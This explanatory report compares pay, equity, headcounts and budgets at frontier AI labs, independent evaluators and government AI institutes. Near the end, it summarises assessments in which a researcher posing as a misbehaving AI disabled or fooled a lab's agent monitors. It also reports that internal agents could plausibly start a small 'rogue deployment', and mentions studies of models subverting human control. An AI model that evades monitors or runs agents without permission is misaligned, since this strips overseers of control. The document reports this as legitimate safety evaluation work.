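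METR could probably pay its senior researchers more than it does and still satisfy the tax authority. Lack of money may not be holding it back either. Barnes has said that METR can raise what it needs and that its real constraint is people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of an interview with Business Insider. But if METR raised salaries, it would have to explain to donors why a charity employee earns $750,000, and its tax return would make its best-paid employees' pay public.

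### Assurance firms and their own shares

After Apollo Research became a company, it offered equity on top of its existing salaries, at least at first. *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, a job advert from before the change, offered £100,000 to £200,000 and did not mention equity. Apollo later advertised evaluation work at the same salary, with equity, parental leave and matched retirement contributions added. Its 2026 range for control researchers is around 30% higher, and Apollo says in its advert that it will be looking to raise salaries "meaningfully" soon, so it evidently still has to compete on cash as well as shares.

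In San Francisco, Apollo's range is still $82,000 lower than METR's at the bottom and $118,000 lower at the top. Someone with offers from both would have to value Apollo's shares at roughly $100,000 a year for the offers to be equal. The shares' value is hard to judge from outside, because Apollo Research's *We're hiring* page says only that the firm benchmarks equity packages by role and experience.

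Goodfire, Irregular and Gray Swan have been companies from the start. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, announced in February 2026 that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. That would pay 100 people $500,000 each for three years if Goodfire spent it on nothing else. Irregular, which tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks, announced $80 million of funding in September 2025. Gray Swan, founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, specializes in breaking models' safeguards. None of the three publishes accounts, so outsiders can't calculate their average cost per employee as they can for Anthropic.

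The more an assurance firm is worth, the more of a lab's share grants it can match on paper. A lab that gives a researcher $400,000 of shares a year is offering $1.6 million over four years. A firm valued at $1.25 billion would have to give each recruit 0.128% of the company to match that. Startups often set aside 10% to 20% of their shares for staff, and a 10% pool would cover 78 such grants, enough for a whole research team. A firm valued at $100 million would have to give each recruit 1.6%, so a 10% pool would cover only six people.

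Even a match on paper may not last, because a young firm sells new shares as it grows. If new investors get 20% of the firm in each of two funding rounds, an employee's 0.128% stake falls to 0.082%, and the firm must be worth 56% more for the stake to keep its value.

Shares also tie the staff's wealth to the firm's sales. Apollo works with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others, and sells monitoring software called Watcher. If a big customer leaves or the product fails, an Apollo researcher's shares lose value, while a METR researcher's salary depends on donors who have no financial stake in the result. Demand for testing comes from the labs and from companies that use AI, so a crash in the labs' shares would probably hurt the testers' shares too.

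### An illustrative four-year comparison

Suppose a lab offers a researcher a salary of $350,000 plus shares worth $400,000 a year at the grant-date price, and an evaluation nonprofit offers $500,000 a year in cash. These numbers are invented but realistic, though they may make the nonprofit's offer look more competitive than it would be, since mid-level researchers at OpenAI seem to earn about $1 million a year. The comparison ignores raises, bonuses and tax, and assumes the researcher stays all four years and keeps every share until the end.

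| Final share price, as a share of the grant price | Lab salary | Lab shares | Lab total | Evaluator total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.4 million | $0 | $1.4 million | $2.0 million |
| 37.5% | $1.4 million | $0.6 million | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| 100% | $1.4 million | $1.6 million | $3.0 million | $2.0 million |
| 300% | $1.4 million | $4.8 million | $6.2 million | $2.0 million |

By choosing the evaluator, the researcher gives up $1 million over four years if the share price doesn't move and $4.2 million if it triples. The evaluator pays more only if the shares end below 37.5% of the grant price.

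That break-even point is the evaluator's extra cash divided by the yearly share grant:

(500,000 − 350,000) ÷ 400,000 = 0.375

Raising the evaluator's pay to $579,000, the top of METR's forensics range, raises the break-even point to 57%. A larger share grant lowers it. Anthropic's average package is about $882,000 a year in stock, at accounting cost, and somewhat more than $400,000 in cash. An evaluator paying $500,000 would pay more than that package only if the shares lost nearly 90% of their value. If the evaluator pays less than the lab's salary, as it would at the bottom of METR's range, the lab job pays more even if the shares become worthless.

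The result depends on how the lab grants equity. The table assumes one grant of $1.6 million at the start, so every share triples in value. If the lab instead grants $400,000 of shares each year at that year's price, the later shares have less time to rise. If the price climbs steadily to triple its original level, all the shares together end up worth $3.3 million and the lab's total is $4.7 million. Options change the result more. If the lab gave options on the same number of shares, with the exercise price set at the grant price, the shares would have to rise by 37.5% before the lab's offer matched the other one. For this reason, labs normally grant more options than they would RSUs.

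### Risk and tax

A fall of more than 62.5% is plausible. Meta's shares lost over three quarters of their value between September 2021 and November 2022, although they later recovered. Frontier labs are younger, and their valuations depend heavily on future growth.

But the evaluator's offer makes more financial sense only if the researcher is quite pessimistic about the lab. If the lab's shares will either triple or become worthless, someone who cares only about the average outcome should take the lab's offer unless the chance of worthlessness is more than 87.5%. That threshold is too high for most people, because they dislike risk. Economists often model this caution by assuming that each doubling of a person's income matters equally to them, whether it is from $1 million to $2 million or from $2 million to $4 million. Under that assumption, the threshold falls to 76%.

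The lab's salary makes its offer hard to beat. Even in the worst case, the researcher has earned $350,000 a year, enough to live comfortably in San Francisco. The calculation would be different for someone whose partner also holds shares in the lab, or who has borrowed against the shares.

Taxes reduce the dollar gap between the two offers but don't change which one pays more. The US taxes RSUs as ordinary income, like salary, when staff receive the shares. A single person in California pays roughly half of each extra dollar above $500,000 in federal, state and payroll taxes. If the share price stays flat, the $250,000 annual gap between the offers therefore shrinks to about $125,000 after tax, or $500,000 over four years. The break-even point hardly changes, because similar tax rates apply to both offers.

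If a lab employee's RSUs turn into shares only when the company lists, several years' worth may arrive at once, and much of the income falls into the highest tax bands. The employee owes tax on the share price that day, so if the shares halve before the lock-up ends, they have paid tax on money they never got. They can use the loss against later investment gains, but against only $3,000 a year of ordinary income. Employers usually hold back some of the shares to cover at least part of the tax, so few people should have to find all the cash themselves.

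Some option plans let staff who exercise early and hold their shares long enough pay the lower federal tax rate for long-term investment gains on the whole increase in the shares' value. An evaluator's cash salary never qualifies for that rate. The tax benefit is largest for the early employees who already gained the most.

### What it costs to leave a lab midway

A researcher who leaves a lab gives up any shares that have not yet vested. Suppose the same researcher took the lab's offer with the full grant at the start, and the share price has tripled after two years. The unvested half of the grant, originally worth $800,000, is now worth $2.4 million. Staying for two more years would bring in $3.1 million at the current price, including salary, while leaving for an evaluator that offers $500,000 a year would bring in $1 million.

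The evaluator job still pays more only if the shares fall below 37.5% of their grant price, which is now 12.5% of the current price. The more the shares have risen, the further they must fall before leaving makes financial sense. A researcher who joined before a large rise and later becomes worried about the lab's safety practices therefore has the strongest financial reason to stay, at least until the shares vest.

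Vesting rules favor the evaluator only when a researcher would leave the lab before any shares vest. At a lab where nothing vests for the first twelve months, a person who quits after eleven months has earned about $321,000 and no shares, while the evaluator would have paid $458,000 over the same period. Someone who doubts they will last a year at such a lab is better off with the evaluator's cash. The advantage ends on the day the first shares vest, and it doesn't exist at labs that have dropped the one-year wait.

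Leaving an evaluator costs an employee much less than leaving a lab, because the employee loses future salary but keeps everything already earned. Evaluation staff are therefore freer to resign over a disagreement, though evaluators also have a harder time keeping them when a lab offers them a job.

### A junior hire

A junior researcher gives up fewer dollars than a senior one, but can give up just as large a percentage of their pay. Suppose a lab offers a new graduate $250,000 a year in salary and $150,000 a year in shares. Over four years, that is worth $1.6 million if the share price stays flat and $2.8 million if it triples. At the bottom of METR's range, $286,000 a year, the graduate would earn $1.14 million over the same period, and the lab's offer would be worth less only if its shares fell below 24% of their grant price. FAR.AI advertises its *Research Engineer* job at $100,000 to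 $190,000 a year. Even at the top of that range, the graduate would earn $760,000 over four years, which is less than the lab's $1 million in salary alone, so the lab would pay more even if its shares became worthless.

Many juniors, however, don't have a lab offer to turn down. FAR.AI encourages applications from software engineers who are new to machine learning, and Apollo has welcomed self-taught candidates with no industry experience. Their realistic alternative may be an ordinary programming job at $150,000, and evaluation work could mean a raise. Irwin (2026) reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that too few people have the skills to staff a demanding audit system. Training newcomers may therefore be cheaper for evaluators than outbidding labs for experienced staff.

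Most newcomers don't seem to start at METR. For its security and infrastructure roles, METR asks for seven or eight years' experience, and in its general advert it asks for someone who has already led large projects. A junior researcher with a lab offer may therefore be choosing between the lab and one of the lower-paying nonprofits, and so giving up more pay than a comparison with METR's salaries would suggest.

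Juniors also have less saved, so they have more reason to value a guaranteed salary over shares. But they have decades to recover from a bad bet, and a few years at a lab would teach them how frontier models are trained, which evaluators need to know. Someone who plans to work in evaluation eventually might reasonably take the lab job first. Three or four years later, however, that person will have unvested shares, and an evaluator trying to hire them will have to compete with those as well.

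## What do government AI institutes pay, and what limits them?

Government institutes pay lower salaries than METR or the labs and offer no equity. Pay tables and laws limit what they can pay. The UK AI Security Institute pays its technical staff up to £145,000 a year (about $196,000), and CAISI, its American counterpart, advertised a similar maximum of $197,200 in February 2026. A technology specialist at the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act, starts at about €53,000, but this is taxed lightly, so take-home pay is higher than the figure suggests.

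### The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute lists its full pay scale in its *Misuse Red Team* advert, which closed on 30 September 2026. The job is to break the safeguards on frontier models, and the institute was open to hiring at any level from junior to principal scientist. The last column below shows the institute's pension contribution, which is 28.97% of base salary and comes on top of the total.

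| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total salary | Employer pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | £11,500 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | £13,700 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | £17,900 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | £21,600 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | £21,600 |

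The allowance is effectively ordinary pay. Staff receive it in the same paycheck as their base salary and can spend it as they like, according to the AI Security Institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. It adds between 63% and 101% to the base. The base salaries look like those of ordinary civil service grades, which would explain why levels 6 and 7 share the same base. A level 7 researcher gets £10,000 to £20,000 more than one at level 6, all of it through the allowance.

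These jobs are not covered by the pay framework that the civil service uses for its other digital and data specialists. The institute says this is because it needs deep technical expertise. Its pay scale still stops at £145,000, possibly because Treasury rules have for years required ministers to approve salaries of £150,000 or more.

The pension is generous. The institute contributes 28.97% of salary excluding the allowance, which at level 7 comes to 15% of total salary. Most private employers in Britain need to contribute only 3% of part of an employee's pay. The civil service also promises a set retirement income instead of a pot of investments. Under the main scheme, each year worked at level 6 or 7 adds roughly £1,730 to the annual pension, which is paid for life and rises with prices.

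The advertised totals haven't changed since at least April 2025, when the job board Jobijoba carried a copy of an earlier advert from the institute, *Societal Resilience Data Scientist / Research Scientist*. Base salaries have risen by 8% to 12% since then, but at every level the institute has cut the allowance by as many pounds as the salary rose. New recruits therefore gain only £1,200 to £1,700 a year in extra pension contributions. METR, by contrast, raised its pay range during 2026.

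The AI Security Institute still pays well by the standards of British public research. *AI Security Research Engineer* (2026), a London job at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, paid £45,505 to £51,241 in April. The lowest total on the AI Security Institute's scale is nearly £14,000 above the top of that range. However, the government's highest technical salary is only £9,000 above the bottom of Apollo Research's London range for control researchers, who also get equity.

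### CAISI and the federal pay cap

The US government pays most of its office staff on the General Schedule, a table of 15 grades with ten steps each, plus a percentage that depends on where the person works. In 2026 the lowest step of grade 13 is $90,925 before this addition and $121,785 with it in Washington. Federal law caps the total at the salary for Level IV of the Executive Schedule, a rank of political appointee. The cap is $197,200 in 2026, even in San Francisco, where the local addition is larger than in Washington.

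CAISI advertises salaries up to the cap. In February, NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026) offered $121,785 to $197,200 for someone to evaluate advanced models and track security risks. Two months earlier, NIST (2025) had advertised another CAISI evaluation job at $120,579 to $195,200, the cap for that year, so both ends of the range rose by 1%. A more junior post, NIST's *AI Standards Architect* (2026), started at $85,447.

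CAISI's parent agency, NIST, has its own pay system, with a few broad bands and performance-based pay, rather than using the General Schedule directly. Managers can start a strong recruit high in a band and give raises without waiting for step-by-step increases. But the cap still applies, and it limits raises most in the top band. NIST's *Physical Scientist Job in Washington, DC* (2025), a top-band post outside CAISI, paid $167,603 to $195,200. A scientist who started at the bottom of that range could get a raise of at most 16% before reaching the cap. In San Francisco, where CAISI also has an office, the top band is even narrower.

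Several special powers make hiring easier, mostly by speeding it up rather than by raising pay. CAISI recruits under direct-hire authority, so it can appoint any qualified applicant without ranking all the candidates or giving preference to veterans. It can also bring in guest researchers without employing them. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists these arrangements alongside federal jobs, and a guest from a university can generally stay on the university's payroll.

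Federal agencies can also pay a recruitment bonus, normally up to 25% of salary for each year the recruit agrees to stay, for up to four years. For someone at the salary cap, that is up to $49,300 a year, which brings total pay to $246,500. METR's lowest salary for general technical staff is $39,000 higher than that. A bigger bonus needs special approval, and a second legal limit caps salary plus bonuses at about $253,000 a year. Agencies can apply to pay a salary of up to that amount for a small number of critical positions, and only the president can approve more. In its advert for a CAISI cyber specialist, NIST mentioned direct hire and its own pay system, but not bonuses or critical pay.

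These powers are of little use for now, because none of the center's six teams was hiring when NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* was updated on 30 September 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reports that the government has renamed the center, previously CAISI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Even if Congress lifted the pay cap, the center's allocation of $10 million a year would keep pay down, because it would cover only about 35 people at METR's minimum salary, with nothing left for computing.

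### The EU AI Office

Technology specialists at the European Commission's AI Office build and run evaluations of general-purpose models and investigate possible breaches of the AI Act. In its July 2026 call, *Job opportunities within the AI Office*, the Commission planned to recruit about 40 people in 2027 across this and three other job profiles. All would be contract agents, temporary staff hired for one year at first and six years at most.

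The EU uses the same pay scale throughout its institutions, and experience largely determines where a contract agent starts on it. In the top group, Function Group IV, which includes specialists, people with less than five years' experience start at grade 13, those with five to 17 years at grade 14 and those with more at grade 16, according to the European Defence Agency's *Remuneration* (2025). From July 2025, grade 13 paid €4,449 a month (about €53,400 a year), grade 14 €5,034 (€60,400) and grade 16 €6,445 (€77,300), according to *Remuneration* (2025) from Fusion for Energy, an EU agency in Barcelona. The next yearly update will probably raise these figures a little.

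The AI Office also employs temporary agents, who fill established posts and earn more than contract agents. A European Commission (2025) vacancy notice for a team leader sought a lawyer with at least five years' expertise in EU legislation. It set the usual starting grade at AD5, with AD6 or AD7 possible and AD8 only in "very exceptional circumstances". AD5 pays €73,800 a year, AD7 €94,500 and AD8 €106,900, on the scale in the European Union's *2025 Annual Update of the Remuneration and Pensions of the Officials* (2025). A university graduate on AD5 earns almost as much as a contract agent with 17 years' experience, so the type of contract can affect a technical applicant's pay more than experience does.

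These gross figures are misleading because EU staff pay no national income tax on their salaries. They instead pay a tax to the EU, along with pension and insurance contributions, and these deductions are small at these grades. AMLA, the EU's anti-money-laundering authority in Frankfurt, estimates that a contract agent on €4,449 a month keeps €3,856 before any allowances, a deduction of about 13%. The amount in Brussels would differ slightly because the EU adjusts pay for local prices. A single person paying ordinary Belgian taxes and social contributions would need a salary of roughly €80,000 a year to keep as much as someone on grade 13 keeps from €53,400.

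Allowances complicate the comparison further, since they depend more on the employee's family and nationality than on the work. At grade 13, a parent of one child receives about €857 a month in household and child allowances. Staff who have moved from another country usually also get a 16% expatriation allowance. Before deductions, a parent who gets all of these would receive about €6,160 a month, while a single, childless Belgian in the same job would receive only the basic salary of €4,449.

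### The institutes against a lab and METR

The table below compares jobs for people with several years' experience, though the employers define seniority differently. It converts pounds at $1.35 and euros at $1.15. The OpenAI and METR salaries are the advertised ranges given earlier for general research staff.

| Employer and role | Date | Yearly salary | In dollars | Equity | Employer pension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
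| OpenAI, alignment researcher | Undated advert | $295,000–$500,000 | Same | Yes | Matched contributions |
| METR, technical staff | 2026 | $286,000–$503,000 | Same | None | Matches up to 8% of salary, about $24,500 at most |
| UK AI Security Institute, level 6 | September 2026 | £125,000–£135,000 | $169,000–$182,000 | None | £21,600 |
| CAISI, technical staff | February 2026 | $122,000–$197,000 | Same | None | Federal pension, plus up to 5% of salary in a savings plan |
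| EU AI Office, contract agent, grade 14 | July 2025 scale | €60,400 | $69,000 | None | EU scheme |
| EU AI Office, temporary agent, AD7 | July 2025 scale | €94,500 | $109,000 | None | EU scheme |

The pay gap between OpenAI and METR is nearly all equity, but government staff also earn lower salaries than lab staff. The illustrative lab offer in the previous section was $350,000 in salary and $400,000 a year in shares. A researcher in the middle of level 6 in London earns about $574,000 less than that, and salary makes up 30% of the shortfall. Someone at CAISI's pay cap earns $553,000 less, and salary makes up 28% of the shortfall. For an EU contract agent on grade 14, salary makes up about 41%, though the EU's low taxes make the true share smaller.

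Salary makes up a larger share of the pay gap for junior staff. The lab offer to a new graduate in the same section was $250,000 in salary and $150,000 in shares. A graduate who starts at level 3 in London earns about $95,000, so salary is roughly half of what they give up.

The lab in this example pays more in salary alone than any of the three government institutes, so its offer would be worth more than theirs however far its shares fell. Even if AI shares crashed, a researcher would earn about twice as much at the lab as at level 6 in London. METR's offer could be worth more than the lab's if the shares fell far enough.

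London pay is generally lower than San Francisco pay, so the comparison with American employers overstates what a British researcher gives up by staying in London. But if OpenAI's range were 10% lower in London, as Apollo's is, it would still start at around $265,000, well above level 7 pay.

Public pensions close only part of the pay gap. The employer's contribution at level 6 is worth about $29,000 a year, a sixth of the salary shortfall in the example. The American and European pensions also suit long careers better than short contracts. Federal staff need five years' service to qualify for the federal pension, but NIST said in its cyber advert that it could extend the appointment only "up to four years" without a new competition. Someone who then left government would get back their own pension contributions and keep most or all of the savings plan, but would not receive a pension. EU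 staff usually need ten years' service. A contract agent limited to six years won't reach that there, but can transfer the value of the pension they have built up to another scheme.

### What the institutes admit about pay

NIST comes closest to admitting a recruitment problem. It justified the direct-hire notice for the cyber job by citing a "severe shortage of candidates" in the occupation. I think this is weak evidence, because an agency generally has to show a shortage or a critical need before it can use direct hire, and NIST used the same sentence to advertise for a physical scientist in December 2025.

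Eligibility rules, as well as pay, would make a cyber specialist hard to find. Applicants for that job had to hold a top-level security clearance already, which a person can get only through a sponsoring employer, and CAISI takes only US citizens. It would therefore have few people to choose from even if it doubled the salary.

The British allowance is stronger evidence, because a department that could recruit frontier AI researchers at £74,605 would have no reason to pay them nearly twice that. The institute also acknowledges in its advert that the normal framework for digital specialists doesn't fit the work. The European Commission makes a smaller concession by listing labor market conditions among the reasons for starting a temporary agent at AD6 or AD7 instead of AD5. This lets it respond to the market, but AD7 pays only about €20,700 a year more than AD5, which is a very small amount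 for a lab.

### Access, clearance and public purpose

Recruits accept lower pay at the institutes in return for benefits other than money. The British institute employs former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some of them may have made enough from lab shares not to mind the salary, but others presumably came for the work.

Much of the British institute's appeal is access. Its staff test several companies' models before release, with plenty of computing power, while a lab employee mostly sees one company's models, though in far more depth. Institute staff can also publish and choose their own research without having to ship a product. However, METR's staff also get early access and publish, and they earn far more. A researcher in the middle of the institute's level 6 earns about $110,000 a year less than the bottom of METR's range. Access and freedom to publish can explain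 why someone would choose the institute over a university or a dull job at a bank, but not why they would accept that much less than METR pays.

Government institutes have the authority of a state, which METR lacks. The British institute's staff work with the Prime Minister's AI adviser and report to officials who can act on what they find. The AI Office can demand documents from a developer, order it to fix a problem and impose fines, so a technical finding there can have legal force. That authority might well be worth a large pay cut to a researcher who wants to change what companies do.

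Security clearance belongs in the same category because it gives access to classified intelligence about how hostile states and criminals might use AI. It matters most for cyber and weapons work, where evaluators without it have to guess at the threat. Clearance also makes people more employable afterwards, especially with defense contractors. But the process keeps many people out. In Britain, mid-level clearance usually requires at least two years' recent residence, and the highest level usually requires ten. The institute eases this restriction by requiring higher clearance only for some jobs, and it can sponsor visas for technical recruits of almost any nationality. CAISI's citizenship rule and the AI Office's EU passport requirement exclude much of the world's AI talent regardless of pay.

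A researcher who joined CAISI in 2025 to inform the public about dangerous models now has less reason to accept the federal pay cap. The center has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned a few months into the job, and it has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. The Associated Press reported in November that officials had also asked the center to answer informally to a White House office. Some people think being closer to the president could bring it prominence and money, while critics fear the White House could alter or bury its findings.

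## How do staff numbers and budgets compare?

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, while METR has about 40. The gap in spending is far wider, with Anthropic now spending in little more than an hour what METR spent in all of 2024. But most of Anthropic's money goes to computing, and most of its employees do work that an evaluator doesn't need to do. It would be fairer to compare METR with the lab employees who test models for danger, but labs seldom disclose how many they have.

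### Headcounts and growth

Late in 2023, The Information reported that Anthropic's staff had grown that year from 85 to 300 and OpenAI's from 375 to 770. The counts below vary in what they include, as the last column shows.

| Organization | Staff | Date | Who counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 300 | Late 2023 | All employees |
| Anthropic | 5,300 | 30 September 2026 | All employees |
| OpenAI | 770 | Late 2023 | All employees |
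| OpenAI | Over 3,000 | Mid-2025 | All employees, by a departing engineer's estimate |
| METR | 25 | Late 2026 | Technical staff only |
| METR | 32 | Late 2026 | Technical and operations staff, without leaders or policy staff |
| Apollo Research | 6 | November 2026 | Only the team for its OpenAI pilot |
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 | 2025 | Technical staff only |
| EU AI Office | Over 125 | 2025 | All units, of which AI safety is one |

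Press reports in mid-2026 gave METR about 35 staff. That is probably a little low by now, because METR names 32 people in technical and operations jobs alone, not counting its leaders and policy staff. The mid-2026 press figure for Anthropic proved more accurate. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* put the company's headcount at roughly 5,000 in June, and added that Google had about 32,000 employees when its revenue was similar. Anthropic therefore has few people for the money it handles, even by the standards of large technology companies, and the gap between it and METR looks smaller in headcount than in budget.

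Anthropic's staff has grown almost eighteenfold since late 2023. Between the end of 2024 and September 2026, the company added about 4,360 people, or 48 a week, which is equivalent to adding METR's entire staff every six days. Apollo Research added five people in half a year. Its *18 Month Update* (2024) presents this as a success because every first-choice candidate accepted an offer and applicants had become more senior. METR started as a project inside another nonprofit and became a separate charity only in December 2023. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), in the spring of 2026 it hired researchers from leading PhD programs and an experienced chief operating officer, and moved some of its contractors into permanent jobs.

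The UK institute is by far the largest evaluator in the table, with at least four times METR's technical staff. The EU AI Office's total overstates its evaluation capacity, because many of its staff work on research funding, industrial policy or legal compliance. If each employee costs $200,000 a year, including benefits, CAISI's $10 million allocation could pay for at most roughly 50 people, not counting guest researchers.

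Figures for the labs' own safety teams are scarce and old. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people at the company had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, and that resignations had cut the number to about 16. OpenAI then had more than 1,000 employees, so even the higher number was under 3% of its staff. Kokotajlo had left in protest and may have defined the team narrowly. OpenAI has also grown a great deal since.

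### Budgets

| Organization | Amount | Period | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About $17.3 billion | July to September 2026 | All operating costs, including equity |
| METR | $8.2 million | Probably 2024 | A year's spending |
| METR | About $71 million | Six months to August 2026 | Donors' commitments |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million (about $89 million) | 2025 | A year's funding |
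| CAISI | $10 million | 2026 | A year's allocation |
| Goodfire | $150 million | February 2026 | One funding round |
| Irregular | $80 million | September 2025 | Announced funding |

The two assurance firms' funding may have to last several years, so it is a poor guide to their annual spending. Government budgets can understate an institute's resources, because the institute may use another public body's computers without paying for them.

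The figure for METR's spending comes from Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, a profile written for grantmakers. The profile also lists revenue of $13.6 million. Impala dates the figures to 2025, but they probably come from METR's 2024 return, the first it filed. The profile lists net assets of $5.4 million, which equal the year's surplus, as one would expect in an organization's first set of accounts.

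Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's filing. Its operating loss was about 3% with equity counted as a cost, so it spent around $17.3 billion in the quarter, or $188 million a day. METR's $8.2 million would cover about 63 minutes of that spending.

Any such ratio quickly goes out of date. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million, which implies costs of about $10.3 billion. If the company came close to that forecast, its costs rose by about two thirds in three months.

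METR's spending averaged about $2 million a quarter in 2024, and Anthropic's third-quarter costs were about 8,400 times that. This is the largest ratio the accounts give and the least informative. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent almost three times as much on computing and infrastructure as on staff, and much of that computing served paying customers, which METR does not have. Counting only Anthropic's staff costs, $1.7 billion in the quarter, lowers the ratio to about 830, and leaving equity out of those costs lowers it to about 310.

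METR has also grown since 2024. If each of its 40 staff now costs $600,000 a year, including benefits and overheads, METR spends $6 million a quarter on staff, and the ratio falls to about 105. That is close to the ratio of headcounts, as expected, because METR's cash pay is similar to a lab's.

Most of Anthropic's staff build products, sell them or run the company. If 3% to 10% of its staff do work comparable to METR's, that would be 160 to 530 people, or four to thirteen times METR's whole staff. (The lower percentage is OpenAI's in 2024; the upper one is a guess that assumes Anthropic gives safety more weight.) A team of 40 facing 300 people who know the systems far better is still at a disadvantage, but it could conceivably do useful work, which is hard to imagine when the ratio is in the thousands.

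The 2024 return also badly understates what METR can now afford. METR's *Updates* records commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, nearly nine times what METR spent in 2024. At $600,000 per person per year, this would support 40 people for about three years. Anthropic spends the same amount in nine hours, but METR could use it to double its staff without immediately needing new donors.

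Donors have also been generous to Epoch AI, a related organization. Its *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, compared with $8.5 million from the same source in April 2025. Funding was tighter at the end of 2024, when Apollo was still looking for donors who would commit at least $1 million a year over the long term, and its leaders were spending much of their time on fundraising.

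### What a handful of people can examine

Most outside assessments in 2026 involved fewer than ten people at a lab for a few weeks or months.

| Evaluator and company | People | Time | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at four companies, February–March 2026 | One team | 4-week window | Risks from AI agents that the companies use internally |
| METR at Anthropic, published March 2026 | 1 | 3 weeks | Part of the system that monitors internal agents |
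| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, published October 2026 | 2 | 3 weeks | The system that monitors internal agents for misalignment |
| METR at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | 6 | Continuing | Risk assessments |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | 6 | 4 months | Whether models try to subvert human control |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | At least 2 | 6 weeks | A selection of OpenAI's alignment tests |

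One person can find a lot in three weeks. In that time, a METR researcher at Anthropic played the part of a misbehaving AI model and tried to get past the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR cautioned that monitors with access to the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately, and that a current model would have to do much of its planning in writing. The two people at OpenAI also found several weaknesses that were new to the company's defenders or at least new in kind.

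Finding a flaw suits a small team, since one good example is enough. Showing that a system has no serious flaws is much harder because someone has to check everything, and that work grows with the number of models, tools and internal uses. A three-week review of part of a monitoring system can't establish that the rest works.

The widest exercise so far shows how METR handles that problem. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over four weeks. It got access to each company's most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and to private information about how staff used them. It inspected selectively, combining six benchmarks with eight open-ended challenges, such as hacking METR's own infrastructure, and with reports of past incidents, some of which the companies had disclosed privately.

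METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation. That is a substantial finding for one small team, but it concerns the strongest defense a company could mount and leaves open how often the companies would investigate.

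By autumn METR's staff were spread across several projects. Between 22 September and 5 November they published a test of an unreleased Claude model, reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, the study of OpenAI's monitoring, and a separate assessment at Anthropic. METR's president also gave written testimony to the US Senate.

The separate assessment came out of a new arrangement, announced in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that gives a METR team access like that of employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) puts the team at six people and describes their access as similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. If all six are technical staff, about a quarter of METR's researchers and engineers are working with a single company. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and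 the consulting firm Accenture, so METR does not have to cover every kind of risk at Anthropic.

METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. But much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to weigh it. Readers of the published version therefore have to trust the judgement of a very small group. In this case, a second outside team with the same access might be more useful than a larger first team, because it could interpret the evidence differently.

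OpenAI has divided the work among more organizations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors on 16 November, so METR now has arrangements inside two rival labs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months on one family of dangers, in which a model tries to undermine the controls on itself or its successors. The team will ask whether training rewards such behavior, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone reading the model's reasoning would notice. That amounts to roughly 100 person-weeks of work, or about 25 for each question.

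Transluce has less time and a narrower brief. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site, during which Transluce's staff will examine a selection of the tests that OpenAI runs on models after their main training. They can use a handful of models, including at least one internal model, and can read safety documents and a large number of records from earlier runs. Transluce has postponed the more complete assessment, with broader access, until early 2027. Even with more staff, it could not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

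Both access and staffing limit these projects, and it isn't always clear which matters more. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to give it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. An evaluator with 200 staff and the same permissions would learn only somewhat more, mainly by reading more of the records.

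Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR cannot check the company, partly because it has too few staff. Gyges also cites METR's social ties to lab staff and says Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Gyges wrote this in September, before the team of six started work.

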